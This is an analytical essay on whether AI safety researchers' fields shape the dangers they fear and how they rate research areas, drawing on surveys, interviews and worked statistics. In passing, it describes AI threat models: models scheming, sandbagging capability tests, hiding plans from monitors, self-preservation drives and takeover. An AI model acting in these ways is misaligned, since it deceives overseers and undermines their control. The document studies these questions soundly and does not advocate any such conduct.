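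Dafoe thinks that building the right institutions is plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks, and that without them it may take "a technical miracle" to get through safely. Kosoy argues that AI alignment needs a mathematical theory. Both could be right if safety requires institutions and theory, but each researcher presents their own kind of work as close to indispensable.

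Neither text is a forecast, though. Dafoe says he concentrates on extreme risks partly because his intended readers prioritise them, and that this doesn't necessarily mean he thinks they are probable. He also advises researchers to give extra weight to questions that interest them and suit their skills and, as a rule of thumb, to begin with the questions that "most grab you". Someone who followed that advice might study nuclear crises because they liked the subject, even if they thought another catastrophe was likelier.

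### Political remedies and technical authors

MIRI is the clearest example of a group that describes a technical danger and proposes a political remedy. It helped found the study of agent foundations but has since changed its strategy. According to MIRI's *Technical Governance*, the institute now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI and has proposed an international agreement against building superintelligence prematurely.

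Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the institute's governance agenda in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think AI development will by default likely end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They list four kinds of risk: people failing to control powerful AI, malicious actors misusing it, great powers going to war, and authoritarian governments locking in their rule. Apart from misuse, these are close to the first three risks on Dafoe's list.

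MIRI compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and prefers the one that begins with countries building an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development. They would later use it for a coordinated halt. Agent-foundations researchers hope to make a strong AI safe by understanding its goals, while a halt would stop anyone from building one before people know how to make it safe. Both approaches can start from the same fear of misaligned AI takeover. Classifying researchers by job would group Barnett and Scher with people who study treaties, but the dangers these two describe include misaligned takeover, which also motivated MIRI's mathematicians.

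In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a danger in the economy, culture and politics, although several of them come from technical alignment research. Arb Research's review lists one of them, David Krueger, among the people working on how AI assistants learn human preferences.

In their scenario, people lose influence without any sudden leap in AI or hostile system. Governments and companies serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over this work, companies and states depend less on serving human interests to survive. An organisation that keeps people in charge may also lose to a competitor that doesn't. People might then keep their formal rights but have less and less power to use them.

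The story resembles Christiano's account of people gradually losing control, though Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on society's declining need for humans. Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't necessarily help. Even if a company's AI did exactly what the company wanted, the company could still have less reason to care about anyone outside it. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation, new fundamental research and ways to strengthen human influence, to interrupt the process while people still have enough power to change it.

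*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and finds that, despite their differences, they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, since a war, an economic crash or a political backlash could interrupt either process. Even so, the scenario is good evidence that some technical researchers describe dangers that technical work can't prevent. It is weaker evidence of how common such researchers are, because people who write an unusual paper together are not a random sample of their field.

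### When one measure helps and harms alignment

The word "alignment" can hide disagreements about what the danger is. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings. For some researchers, an aligned AI reliably does the tasks people give it. For others, it avoids harming society in ways such as spreading misinformation or reinforcing prejudice. A third group calls an AI aligned if it isn't pursuing goals that could lead it to take over.

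Jha and colleagues' main example is a method that makes chatbots state fewer falsehoods. People worried about misinformation have good reason to welcome it, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes AI systems more competent. A model that understands its own situation better could scheme more effectively, or deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. Jha and colleagues say that a researcher with this worry may find the method undesirable unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

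Developers can also train a model to write out its reasoning without offending users. This helps the product behave as intended, but it may teach the model to hide its plans, which would weaken one of the main ways of monitoring it.

Even people who fear the same scenario can want opposite changes. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might want chatbots to contradict users more often, so that people don't each end up with their own flattering false beliefs. Someone else with the same worry might object that this gives AI companies too much power over what people believe.

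Jha and colleagues trace these conflicts to differences in threat models, methods and values. The difference in methods is about how much speculation is acceptable. Researchers who study takeover have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, and they expect many weaknesses of current systems to disappear. Researchers who study social harms often prefer evidence about systems already in use, and some consider talk of takeover a distraction.

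The paper infers too much about researchers' beliefs from their priorities. Jha and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another conception of alignment must find takeover implausible. But Davidson takes AI takeover seriously and still recommends work on coups because they are more neglected. It would be easy to make the same mistake when comparing the four families in this section and the last.

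Jha and colleagues answer the objection that conceptions of alignment rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several conceptions. Independent testing can too, but only if the auditors test for the right thing. A test for demographic bias is little help in finding out whether a model could copy itself. Jha and colleagues show by example that a measure can help one kind of alignment and harm another, but they don't measure how often this happens because, they argue, researchers need clear concepts before they can count anything.

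The table below compares the scenarios that prominent texts in each family describe. It doesn't show how many people in each family believe them.

| Family | Scenario most often stated | Step the work addresses | A clear exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | An AI behaves well while hiding a dangerous goal | Finding the goal before people rely on the AI | Nanda still wants to detect deceptive AI, but doubts that interpretability will do it reliably |
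| Evaluations | An AI gains a dangerous ability or tendency before people are ready | Warning developers and governments early | In Hobbhahn's chaos scenario, people see the warnings and carry on |
| Agent foundations | A strong AI pursues a goal that looked safe in weaker systems | Understanding goals well enough to design or check the AI | Cotra also distrusts success on current systems, but considers interpretability and better training methods |
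| AI governance | Racing, war or a power grab leads to catastrophe | Changing incentives and limiting who can build or control AI | MIRI wants an international halt to prevent misaligned AI takeover |

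## Do surveys find that a researcher's field predicts the danger the researcher fears?

Surveys find at most a weak link between researchers' fields and the dangers they fear. In 2020, safety and governance researchers seem to have given slightly more weight to the catastrophes closest to their own field, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Researchers disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe is, and the sharpest divide on that question is between one organisation and the rest. None of the published results separates interpretability researchers from people who work on evaluations or agent foundations, so the surveys test the question only roughly.

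### The 2020 scenario survey

The most direct test is the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations in August 2020. Seventy-five replied. They assumed that an AI catastrophe had occurred and gave a probability to each possible cause: superintelligence, influence-seeking AIs, gradual loss of control, war, misuse and "other scenarios".

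The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". But individual researchers rated some scenarios more likely than others. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less each. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

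Clarke and colleagues compare this spread with an extreme case in which researchers belong to six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. Their answers would then differ from the average by about 28 percentage points. They actually differed by 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario. So researchers disagreed a lot, but most of them spread their worry over several dangers. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

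Some of this disagreement might come from people's fields. Clarke and colleagues published a shortened version of the results, without a breakdown by field, and offered the full version on request. The blogger Scott Alexander saw the full version and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people in government and policy work were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were more worried about failing to solve "hard optimization problems". He found the graphs hard to read but put the difference "on the order of 10% vs. 15%".

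The own-field gap, which is how much higher people in a field rate the danger their field addresses than people outside it do, would then be about 5 points. Alexander doesn't say how many people were in each group, or whether the graphs showed means or medians. "Hard optimization problems" isn't one of the survey's options, but presumably covers some or all of the three scenarios about misaligned AI.

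### Could a five-point gap be chance?

A rough calculation shows how little 75 answers can establish. Suppose that half the respondents worked in policy and half in technical research, which gives 37.5 people per group. For the superintelligence scenario, the average distance from the mean was 13 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1.25 times that, or 16.25 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

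16.25 × √(1/37.5 + 1/37.5) ≈ 3.75 points

A gap of 5 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. Two groups with identical views would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points in the expected direction to about 2 points in the opposite one.

The same assumptions show how large a survey would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

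2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.25² / 5² ≈ 165 people

That is 330 people in total, and Clarke and colleagues wrote to only 135. With 75 respondents, they had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

These figures are approximate because the answers were probably skewed and the groups may have been unequal. Some respondents also skipped questions because they were instructed not to estimate the probability of a scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This may have hidden some of the gap, if technical researchers who had thought little about war left that question blank.

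Alexander reports that each group favoured the dangers in its own field. Finding this tendency in both groups adds less support than it might seem to, because the probabilities should add up to 100%. A policy researcher who gives war a larger share has less left for misaligned AI, so both results could reflect the same difference between the groups.

The survey can't confirm a small gap, but it is good evidence against a large one. If most policy researchers mainly feared war and misuse while most technical researchers mainly feared misaligned AI, 37 people per group would have been enough to show it. If the true gap were 5 points, knowing a researcher's field would barely help anyone guess their fears. With that gap, and under the bell-curve assumption, a randomly chosen policy researcher would give war a higher probability than a randomly chosen technical researcher about 59% of the time.

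Another result from the survey counts against a strong link. If governance researchers shared a worry about human conflict, people who gave war a high probability should also have given misuse a high probability. Clarke told a reader who asked about this that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". This evidence is imperfect because the scenarios' probabilities had to add up to 100%, which could hide a modest positive correlation.

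The other result is that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to think other scenarios were likelier to happen first. Some of them may have changed jobs, but because they were a mixed group of researchers, it seems more likely that they were all following the same arguments and news about AI.

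Clarke also doubts that fields and scenarios correspond closely enough for this kind of comparison. When a reader tried to infer each field's importance by matching it to a scenario, Clarke replied that there is no one-to-one mapping, since some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. If each field were matched to a single scenario anyway, governance researchers who fear misaligned AI, as MIRI's do, would count as evidence against the own-field gap.

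### MIRI and everyone else

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research, and how likely the same loss is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question covered how these broad kinds of failure would unfold.

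Respondents could tick a box for technical safety research, a box for governance or strategy research, both, or neither. Bensinger published the individual answers, so anyone can calculate each group's averages. The table leaves out the one person who gave ranges instead of numbers. Four of the five MIRI respondents also appear in the first row.

| Group | People | Loss from too little technical research: mean (median) | Loss from AI not doing what was intended: mean (median) |
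|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research only | 26 | 34% (22.5%) | 42% (35%) |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 19% (12%) | 32% (16.5%) |
| MIRI staff | 5 | 70% (80%) | 80% (70%) |
| Other stated affiliations | 22 | 19% (12.5%) | 28% (26%) |

Technical researchers' mean answer was 15 points higher on the first question (standard error about 9) and 10 points higher on the second (standard error about 11). Both differences are in the direction we would expect if researchers feared the dangers their own field works on more than others do, but either difference could be due to chance. Excluding the four technical researchers from MIRI reduces the second difference to 4 points.

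The difference looks larger among respondents from five research organisations. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at those organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a failure much like the one in the first question. Of the 15 respondents who did technical research, 10 gave more than 10%, compared with 1 of the 4 who did only governance or strategy. Much of this contrast depends on the threshold, because five of these 19 people answered exactly 10%. If the threshold is "at least 10%", the counts become 13 of 15 and 3 of 4.

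The difference between MIRI and the other organisations is much less likely to be due to chance. On the second question, the lowest answer from MIRI staff was 66%, and the highest from the 22 people at other named organisations was 63%. If affiliation made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 80,000 chance that the five MIRI staff would give the five highest answers among these 27 people.

MIRI was known for agent foundations, so this is the closest any of the surveys comes to comparing agendas. But it can't separate the agenda from the organisation, because MIRI's staff talked to each other, read the same arguments and chose to work at a place with a reputation for pessimism. The difference could therefore come from selection (who joins, stays or answers) rather than from anyone changing their mind. Bensinger also warned that people might have answered differently because they knew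 the person asking thought the risk was high.

Seventeen respondents gave no affiliation, and a few of their answers were as high as those from MIRI staff. Some of these respondents may have worked at MIRI, or pessimism may also have been common elsewhere. A high answer is also weak evidence of which scenario a person fears.

The results also depend heavily on who receives a survey. Clarke and colleagues asked their respondents how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, whether through misalignment, misuse or war. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Bensinger's second question covered only part of that danger, yet the median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. Since part of a danger can't be more likely than the whole, the two surveys must have reached different people or led people to answer differently.

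The medians of Bensinger's survey and the survey by Clarke and colleagues are 20 points apart, four times the own-field gap that Alexander reported. The difference probably reflects both who responded and how the questions were asked. MIRI staff made up about 19% of Bensinger's respondents with a stated affiliation and about 2% of Clarke's. Bensinger let people write any number, but Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The surveys also defined a catastrophe somewhat differently.

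### What safety leaders want more of

A newer survey covers AI-enabled human takeover, which was missing from the 2020 list. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees where the field should put more or fewer resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

Of these, 43 people (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), the average answer was +0.78 for this danger and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover. Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

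The organisers didn't publish a breakdown by job, so it's unclear how many of these people were technical researchers. If many were, the survey would be strong evidence that researchers don't simply promote their own field. The organisers did split the answers about misaligned takeover by when people expected AGI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and people who expected it later leaned towards less.

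A person can also want more work on a danger without fearing it most. One respondent said that all the dangers on the list deserved more support and that the answers mainly showed which ones seemed neglected. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, while others may have wanted more for every danger.

A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas. The reading list then included memos by prominent supporters of those ideas that called for more work on human takeover. The critic argued that polling the attendees mostly amplified opinions that were already popular, and that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

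One organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested. They had recommended particular memos only at the start, then let attendees' votes decide which were most prominent. Many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full programme, though the organiser didn't have complete data on this. Another commenter listed groups the meeting might have underrepresented, including MIRI's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

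If the critic is right, the survey is still evidence about where threat models come from. A few widely read memos may influence people in many jobs, which would make their fears more alike whatever their fields.

### Surveys of wider groups of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has the largest set of comparisons between fields. It began in June 2025 and regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts. Its first three rounds included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy.

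LEAP's researchers compared pairs of these groups 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the comparisons (7.8%). If the groups had identical views, about 20 (5%) would be significant by chance. The researchers concluded that fields did not differ systematically, although individual experts disagreed widely.

This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference. Alexander's 5-point gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If gaps that large were common between LEAP's groups, roughly a third to a half of the comparisons should have been significant, assuming about 70 answers per group. So the typical gap on these questions must be much smaller.

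But the questions in those rounds were mostly about AI progress and adoption, such as how many working hours will involve AI assistance, how much electricity AI will use and how many new drugs it will discover. Two people can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether a powerful AI would hide its goals. Most of the experts were not alignment researchers either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' answers to further questions LEAP asked in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and 2% if it progressed slowly. With rapid progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

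Answers to these questions could show whether policy experts worry more about authoritarian governments and computer scientists more about AI systems. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary groups all the experts together, separating them only from the general public and from superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions.

Surveys of AI researchers in general find that safety researchers differ from others mostly about how serious the danger is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive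 to preserve itself.

Members of the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety concepts. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it may equally be that people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. Familiarity was also only weakly correlated with most of these opinions.

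Safety researchers differed from academics and people in industry more about how worried to be than about one part of the threat model, whether self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for "catastrophic risks are overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36.

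These averages come from very few people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Field also groups them together, so an interpretability researcher and an evaluator would count as the same kind of expert.

An older survey found a similar difference. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among those in ordinary technical AI research. People who think the subject is silly may not have responded, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

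A much larger survey found only small differences between workplaces. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. One question asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% compared with 4%) and job losses (9% compared with 7%). About 2% of people at universities and research organisations named environmental damage, but no one at a company did.

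Beliefs about AI made at least as much difference. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't compare researchers by agenda. So few people named existential risk that even this large sample would contain only a small number from each alignment agenda.

### What broad categories hide

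The surveys differ in what they measure and in who answered them. The table covers those most directly related to a researcher's field.

| Survey | What people estimated or rated | Groups compared in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Which scenario would cause a catastrophe, and how likely any catastrophe is | Policy and technical researchers, through Alexander's summary |
| Bensinger, 2021 | How likely two broad kinds of failure are | Technical and strategy researchers, and organisations |
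| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Overall risk, and which dangers and kinds of work need more resources | People with earlier and later AGI forecasts |
| LEAP, 2025 | Mostly AI progress and adoption | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts |
| LEAP, 2026 | Catastrophe, smaller harms and authoritarianism | Experts, superforecasters and the public |
| Field, 2025 | Agreement with general statements about AI risk | Safety researchers, academics and industry |

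Only the survey by Clarke and colleagues asked people to compare several complete scenarios. Its broad groups could still hide a strong match between particular agendas and particular fears. Suppose a quarter of technical researchers work on interpretability and give misaligned takeover 15 points more than everyone else does. If the other technical researchers agree with the governance researchers, the technical average is only 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 points above the governance average. A survey of 75 people would probably not detect that difference.

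Differences within the technical group could also cancel out. If evaluators gave misuse more weight than average and agent-foundations researchers gave it less, the average for technical researchers might match that for governance researchers. The scenarios are also broad, so an interpretability researcher who fears hidden goals and a theorist who fears a slightly wrong goal might both choose the superintelligence scenario, although they disagree about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

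A survey that compared agendas might not need many respondents. The number required falls with the square of the gap between groups, so detecting a 15-point difference takes about 20 people per group, compared with 165 for a smaller difference. The survey would have to ask researchers what their agenda is, how likely they think a catastrophe of any kind is, and what form they expect it to take, in enough detail to distinguish hidden goals from misuse or a gradual loss of control.

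### Seventeen interviews

Interviews come closer to that level of detail. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and what research or other activity would most reduce the danger. Seven experts broadly accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Six experts supported it and two opposed it.

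Several interviewees described a danger and a remedy that fit closely together:

- Evan Hubinger thought deception was the main dangerous property to look for in AI systems, and that mechanistic interpretability was the only way to rule it out completely.
- Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems would not learn to follow social and legal rules, so that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions, much as depositors do in a bank run. Hadfield was running experiments on whether AI systems could learn such rules.
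- Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. Belrose recommended open-source AI, which would give more people access to the technology even though it makes misuse somewhat easier.

These matches are much closer than any in the surveys, partly because the interviewees could describe dangers that no questionnaire listed. In the 2020 survey, Hadfield's collapse of trust would have fallen under "other scenarios". That option had the highest median, so it may have hidden some of the strongest matches between researchers' fears and their work.

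The order of the questions also encouraged a match between the catastrophe interviewees described and the research they favored. After describing a catastrophe, they were asked to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented one and explain how. They then named the most useful research and its theory of change. Someone who had just described deceptive AI would naturally go on to discuss ways of detecting deception.

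Other interviewees fit the pattern less well. David Krueger, one of the technical researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought the fundamental problem was that people are bad at global coordination. Krueger wanted more work to show policymakers why AI needs governing. The fear fits the recommendation, but neither fits Krueger's technical work on AI assistants. A survey would therefore have recorded a match only if it compared people's fears with their recommendations rather than their jobs.

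Holly Elmore recommended public outreach and regulation without choosing a scenario, because she thought it was enough that nobody could show AI wouldn't cause a disaster. Adam Gleave took AI takeover seriously and recommended research on making AI systems hard to trick, since one AI can't reliably supervise another that can hack it. But the same research would also make it harder for criminals to misuse AI, so someone who mainly feared misuse could have recommended it too.

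The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the 17 are not a representative sample. Their answers show that close matches exist, but not how common they are. Elmore said AI safety people were guilty of motivated reasoning when they decided that the best way to save the world was work they happened to find "fun and interesting". To check that against the six people who favoured mechanistic interpretability, a reader would need to know how many already worked on it, but the write-up mostly omits what each person was working on.

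## Do researchers rate their own line of work above others?

Researchers may well rate their own line of work above others, but nobody has measured this properly. A fair test would compare how people rate their own research area with how outsiders rate it. In the most detailed ranking of research areas, specialists rated their own specialties, so it includes almost no ratings from outsiders. An older survey had everyone rate every direction, but its published results don't compare ratings from people who work on a direction with ratings from people who don't.

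### Specialists rating their own specialties

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate these areas, 53 did.

Raters scored two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get each area's "promise", out of a maximum of 25.

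O'Brien and colleagues concluded from their survey that experts preferred practical evaluation to theory. Six of the ten areas rated most promising were about testing for dangerous capabilities, while mathematical theories of how neural networks learn came near the bottom. But mostly different people rated the two kinds of work, because respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20 and rated only the areas in those categories. The invitations also went mainly to people who had written papers that the organisers had picked as examples of each area, which made respondents even more likely to be rating areas they worked in.

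If evaluation researchers give their area 4.5 for importance and theorists give theirs 3.5, evaluation might be more important. The two areas might also be equally important, with evaluation researchers adding a point out of attachment to their work. The survey's scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents also had a reason to rate their own areas generously, because the opening page told them that the results would guide funders.

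O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether experts favoured their own areas, because the survey was anonymous. They say they asked people to stay within their expertise partly to make any such bias "more uniform across areas". If every group adds half a point to its own importance scores, the order of the areas stays the same. But this assumes that all the groups are about equally attached to their work, which nobody could check. The restriction was also practical, since few people would answer questions on 105 areas.

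### Harsh specialists

Some areas ranked low even though their raters had chosen the category. Embedded agency, the agent-foundations problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, came 59th of the 76 ranked areas. Its 11 raters gave it an average of 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. The analysis of features and circuits inside models, a central part of interpretability, came 60th. Its seven importance ratings had a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, so at least one rater must have strongly agreed that it was important and at least one must have strongly disagreed.

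So specialists don't rate everything near their own work highly, though people who chose a category didn't necessarily work on everything in it. The category containing embedded agency also covered control theory and the formal verification of AI systems, so some of its raters may have seen embedded agency more as a competing approach than as their own.

Comparisons within a category are therefore more trustworthy. Largely the same seven or eight people rated all the interpretability areas, and they gave checking and applying interpretability methods an importance score of 4.38, almost a point higher than circuits. A general fondness for interpretability could explain a difference between interpretability and evaluation, but not this one, because it would raise both interpretability scores.

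Some specialists also thought their area was important but doubted that money would help much. Four people rated research on controlling access to AI models and gave it 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. The low tractability score seems candid, although specialists hoping for a larger budget might also say that $10 million won't be enough.

### A ranking built on few answers

The 53 respondents rated about ten areas each, so each area received only about five ratings on average. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability. These included every area on fairness, ethics and privacy, as well as research on preventing AI from concentrating power. The ranking leaves out this last area, the one most directly concerned with AI-enabled human takeover, because too few specialists in it answered.

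The top area, forecasting what new abilities models will gain as they grow, received three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings. If one of the three people who rated its importance had chosen "neutral" instead, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.42 and it would have come sixth. The area that did come sixth, finding hidden capabilities in models, was rated by 16 people.

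O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales, and read this as broad optimism about the field. But a person who rates ten areas has ten chances to find a favourite. If the chance of such a high score were 30% for each area, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The result is about what we would expect from moderately optimistic people, and it doesn't show unusual optimism or unusual attachment to their fields. It would be surprising if researchers had chosen fields in which they thought nothing was worth funding.

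### When everyone rates everything

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers how promising they found each of several broad research directions, regardless of what they worked on themselves. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by methods for making current kinds of models behave, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and lastly theoretical work.

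Respondents also predicted how the group as a whole would answer, and on average they did well at predicting which research directions the group favoured in 2024. They did worse on some other questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, for example, but thought their colleagues did. Their accuracy about research directions is some evidence against the idea that researchers assume everyone shares their enthusiasm for their own work, but it is weak evidence, because errors can cancel out in an average. If interpretability researchers overestimated the popularity of interpretability and everyone else underestimated it, the average prediction could still be right.

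A field's average rating across all respondents also depends on how many of them work in it. Suppose that 50 respondents work on interpretability, 50 on evaluations and 25 on theory, and that everyone rates their own field 4.5 and the others 3.5. Interpretability and evaluations then average 3.9 each, and theory averages 3.7, which is lower only because fewer respondents work on it.

In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a fuller version of AE Studio's write-up, a representative of the training programme MATS said that its applicants and prospective mentors also favoured interpretability and evaluations over theory. This suggests that AE Studio's respondents weren't unusual. But applicants to a research programme mostly want to work on what they rate highly, so the popular directions probably also had the most insiders.

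AE Studio recruited respondents through an open call and promised to donate $40 to charity for each one. Its *Survey for alignment researchers!* encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to answer. One critic expected this approach to attract junior people with time to spare, and one respondent wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The reply reasonably addresses the concern about experience, but it doesn't include how many respondents worked on interpretability.

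AE Studio put the anonymised answers and its analysis code online in the *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can split the respondents by, for instance, whether they have published a paper. The missing comparison between insiders and outsiders would require knowing each respondent's research direction. The write-up mentions questions about people's role and how involved they were in the field, but none about the direction they worked on. AE Studio's companion survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, did record which cause each respondent worked on. Employers would be a crude substitute for research directions, because someone at METR probably works on evaluations, but someone at Anthropic or OpenAI could work on almost anything.

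AE Studio also had a stake in the result. Berg and colleagues disclose that their company pursues neglected approaches, most of which would count as unpopular "theory work". They suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They call these directions "something of a local optimum", meaning better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. Their evidence is that respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI, or that it covered enough of the plausible approaches.

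The complaint about coverage does support new approaches. The pessimism about being on track is more ambiguous, since it could equally support spending far more on interpretability, or slowing AI down, which more than 60% of respondents favoured. Berg and colleagues interpreted the survey as a reason to pursue their organisation's agenda, which came last in it. They may be right, and they published the data for others to check, but their interpretation is also an example of researchers' opinions matching their agenda.

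### Comparing insiders with outsiders

A better survey would ask everyone to rate every direction, as AE Studio's did, and also ask what each person works on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that future surveys record raters' expertise. The table shows made-up results in which three groups of equal size rate importance from 1 to 5.

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
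| Rated by interpretability researchers | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Rated by evaluation researchers | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Rated by theorists | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Average of the two outside groups | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Insiders' rating minus outsiders' | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Researchers gave their own fields similar ratings, with interpretability at 4.5, theory at 4.4 and evaluations at 4.2. Researchers outside each field rated evaluations highest and theory lowest by a wide margin. The insiders' ratings alone would not show this large disagreement about theory.

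Some groups may also give higher scores to everything, which would distort the gap for a single field. Averaging the gaps over all three fields removes this distortion, because each group then counts equally as insiders and as outsiders. The average gap is (1.2 + 0.3 + 1.8) ÷ 3 = 1.1 points.

Such a survey needn't be large. Suppose it has three groups of 20 people, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between 20 insiders and 40 outsiders is √(1/20 + 1/40), or about 0.27 points. That would be enough to detect the gaps for interpretability and theory, though not the small one for evaluations. The total of 60 people is seven more than answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Respondents would have to rate a handful of broad directions instead of 105 narrow areas.

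The wording of the question matters as well. A critic of AE Studio's companion survey pointed out that people can call everything "promising", and that the word may suit young ventures better than established ones. Limiting how many options people can pick would help. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts from several disciplines each picked the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and seven other experts judged how difficult each priority would be. To measure whether experts favour their own line of work, the organisers would still have to compare each expert's choices with that expert's specialty.

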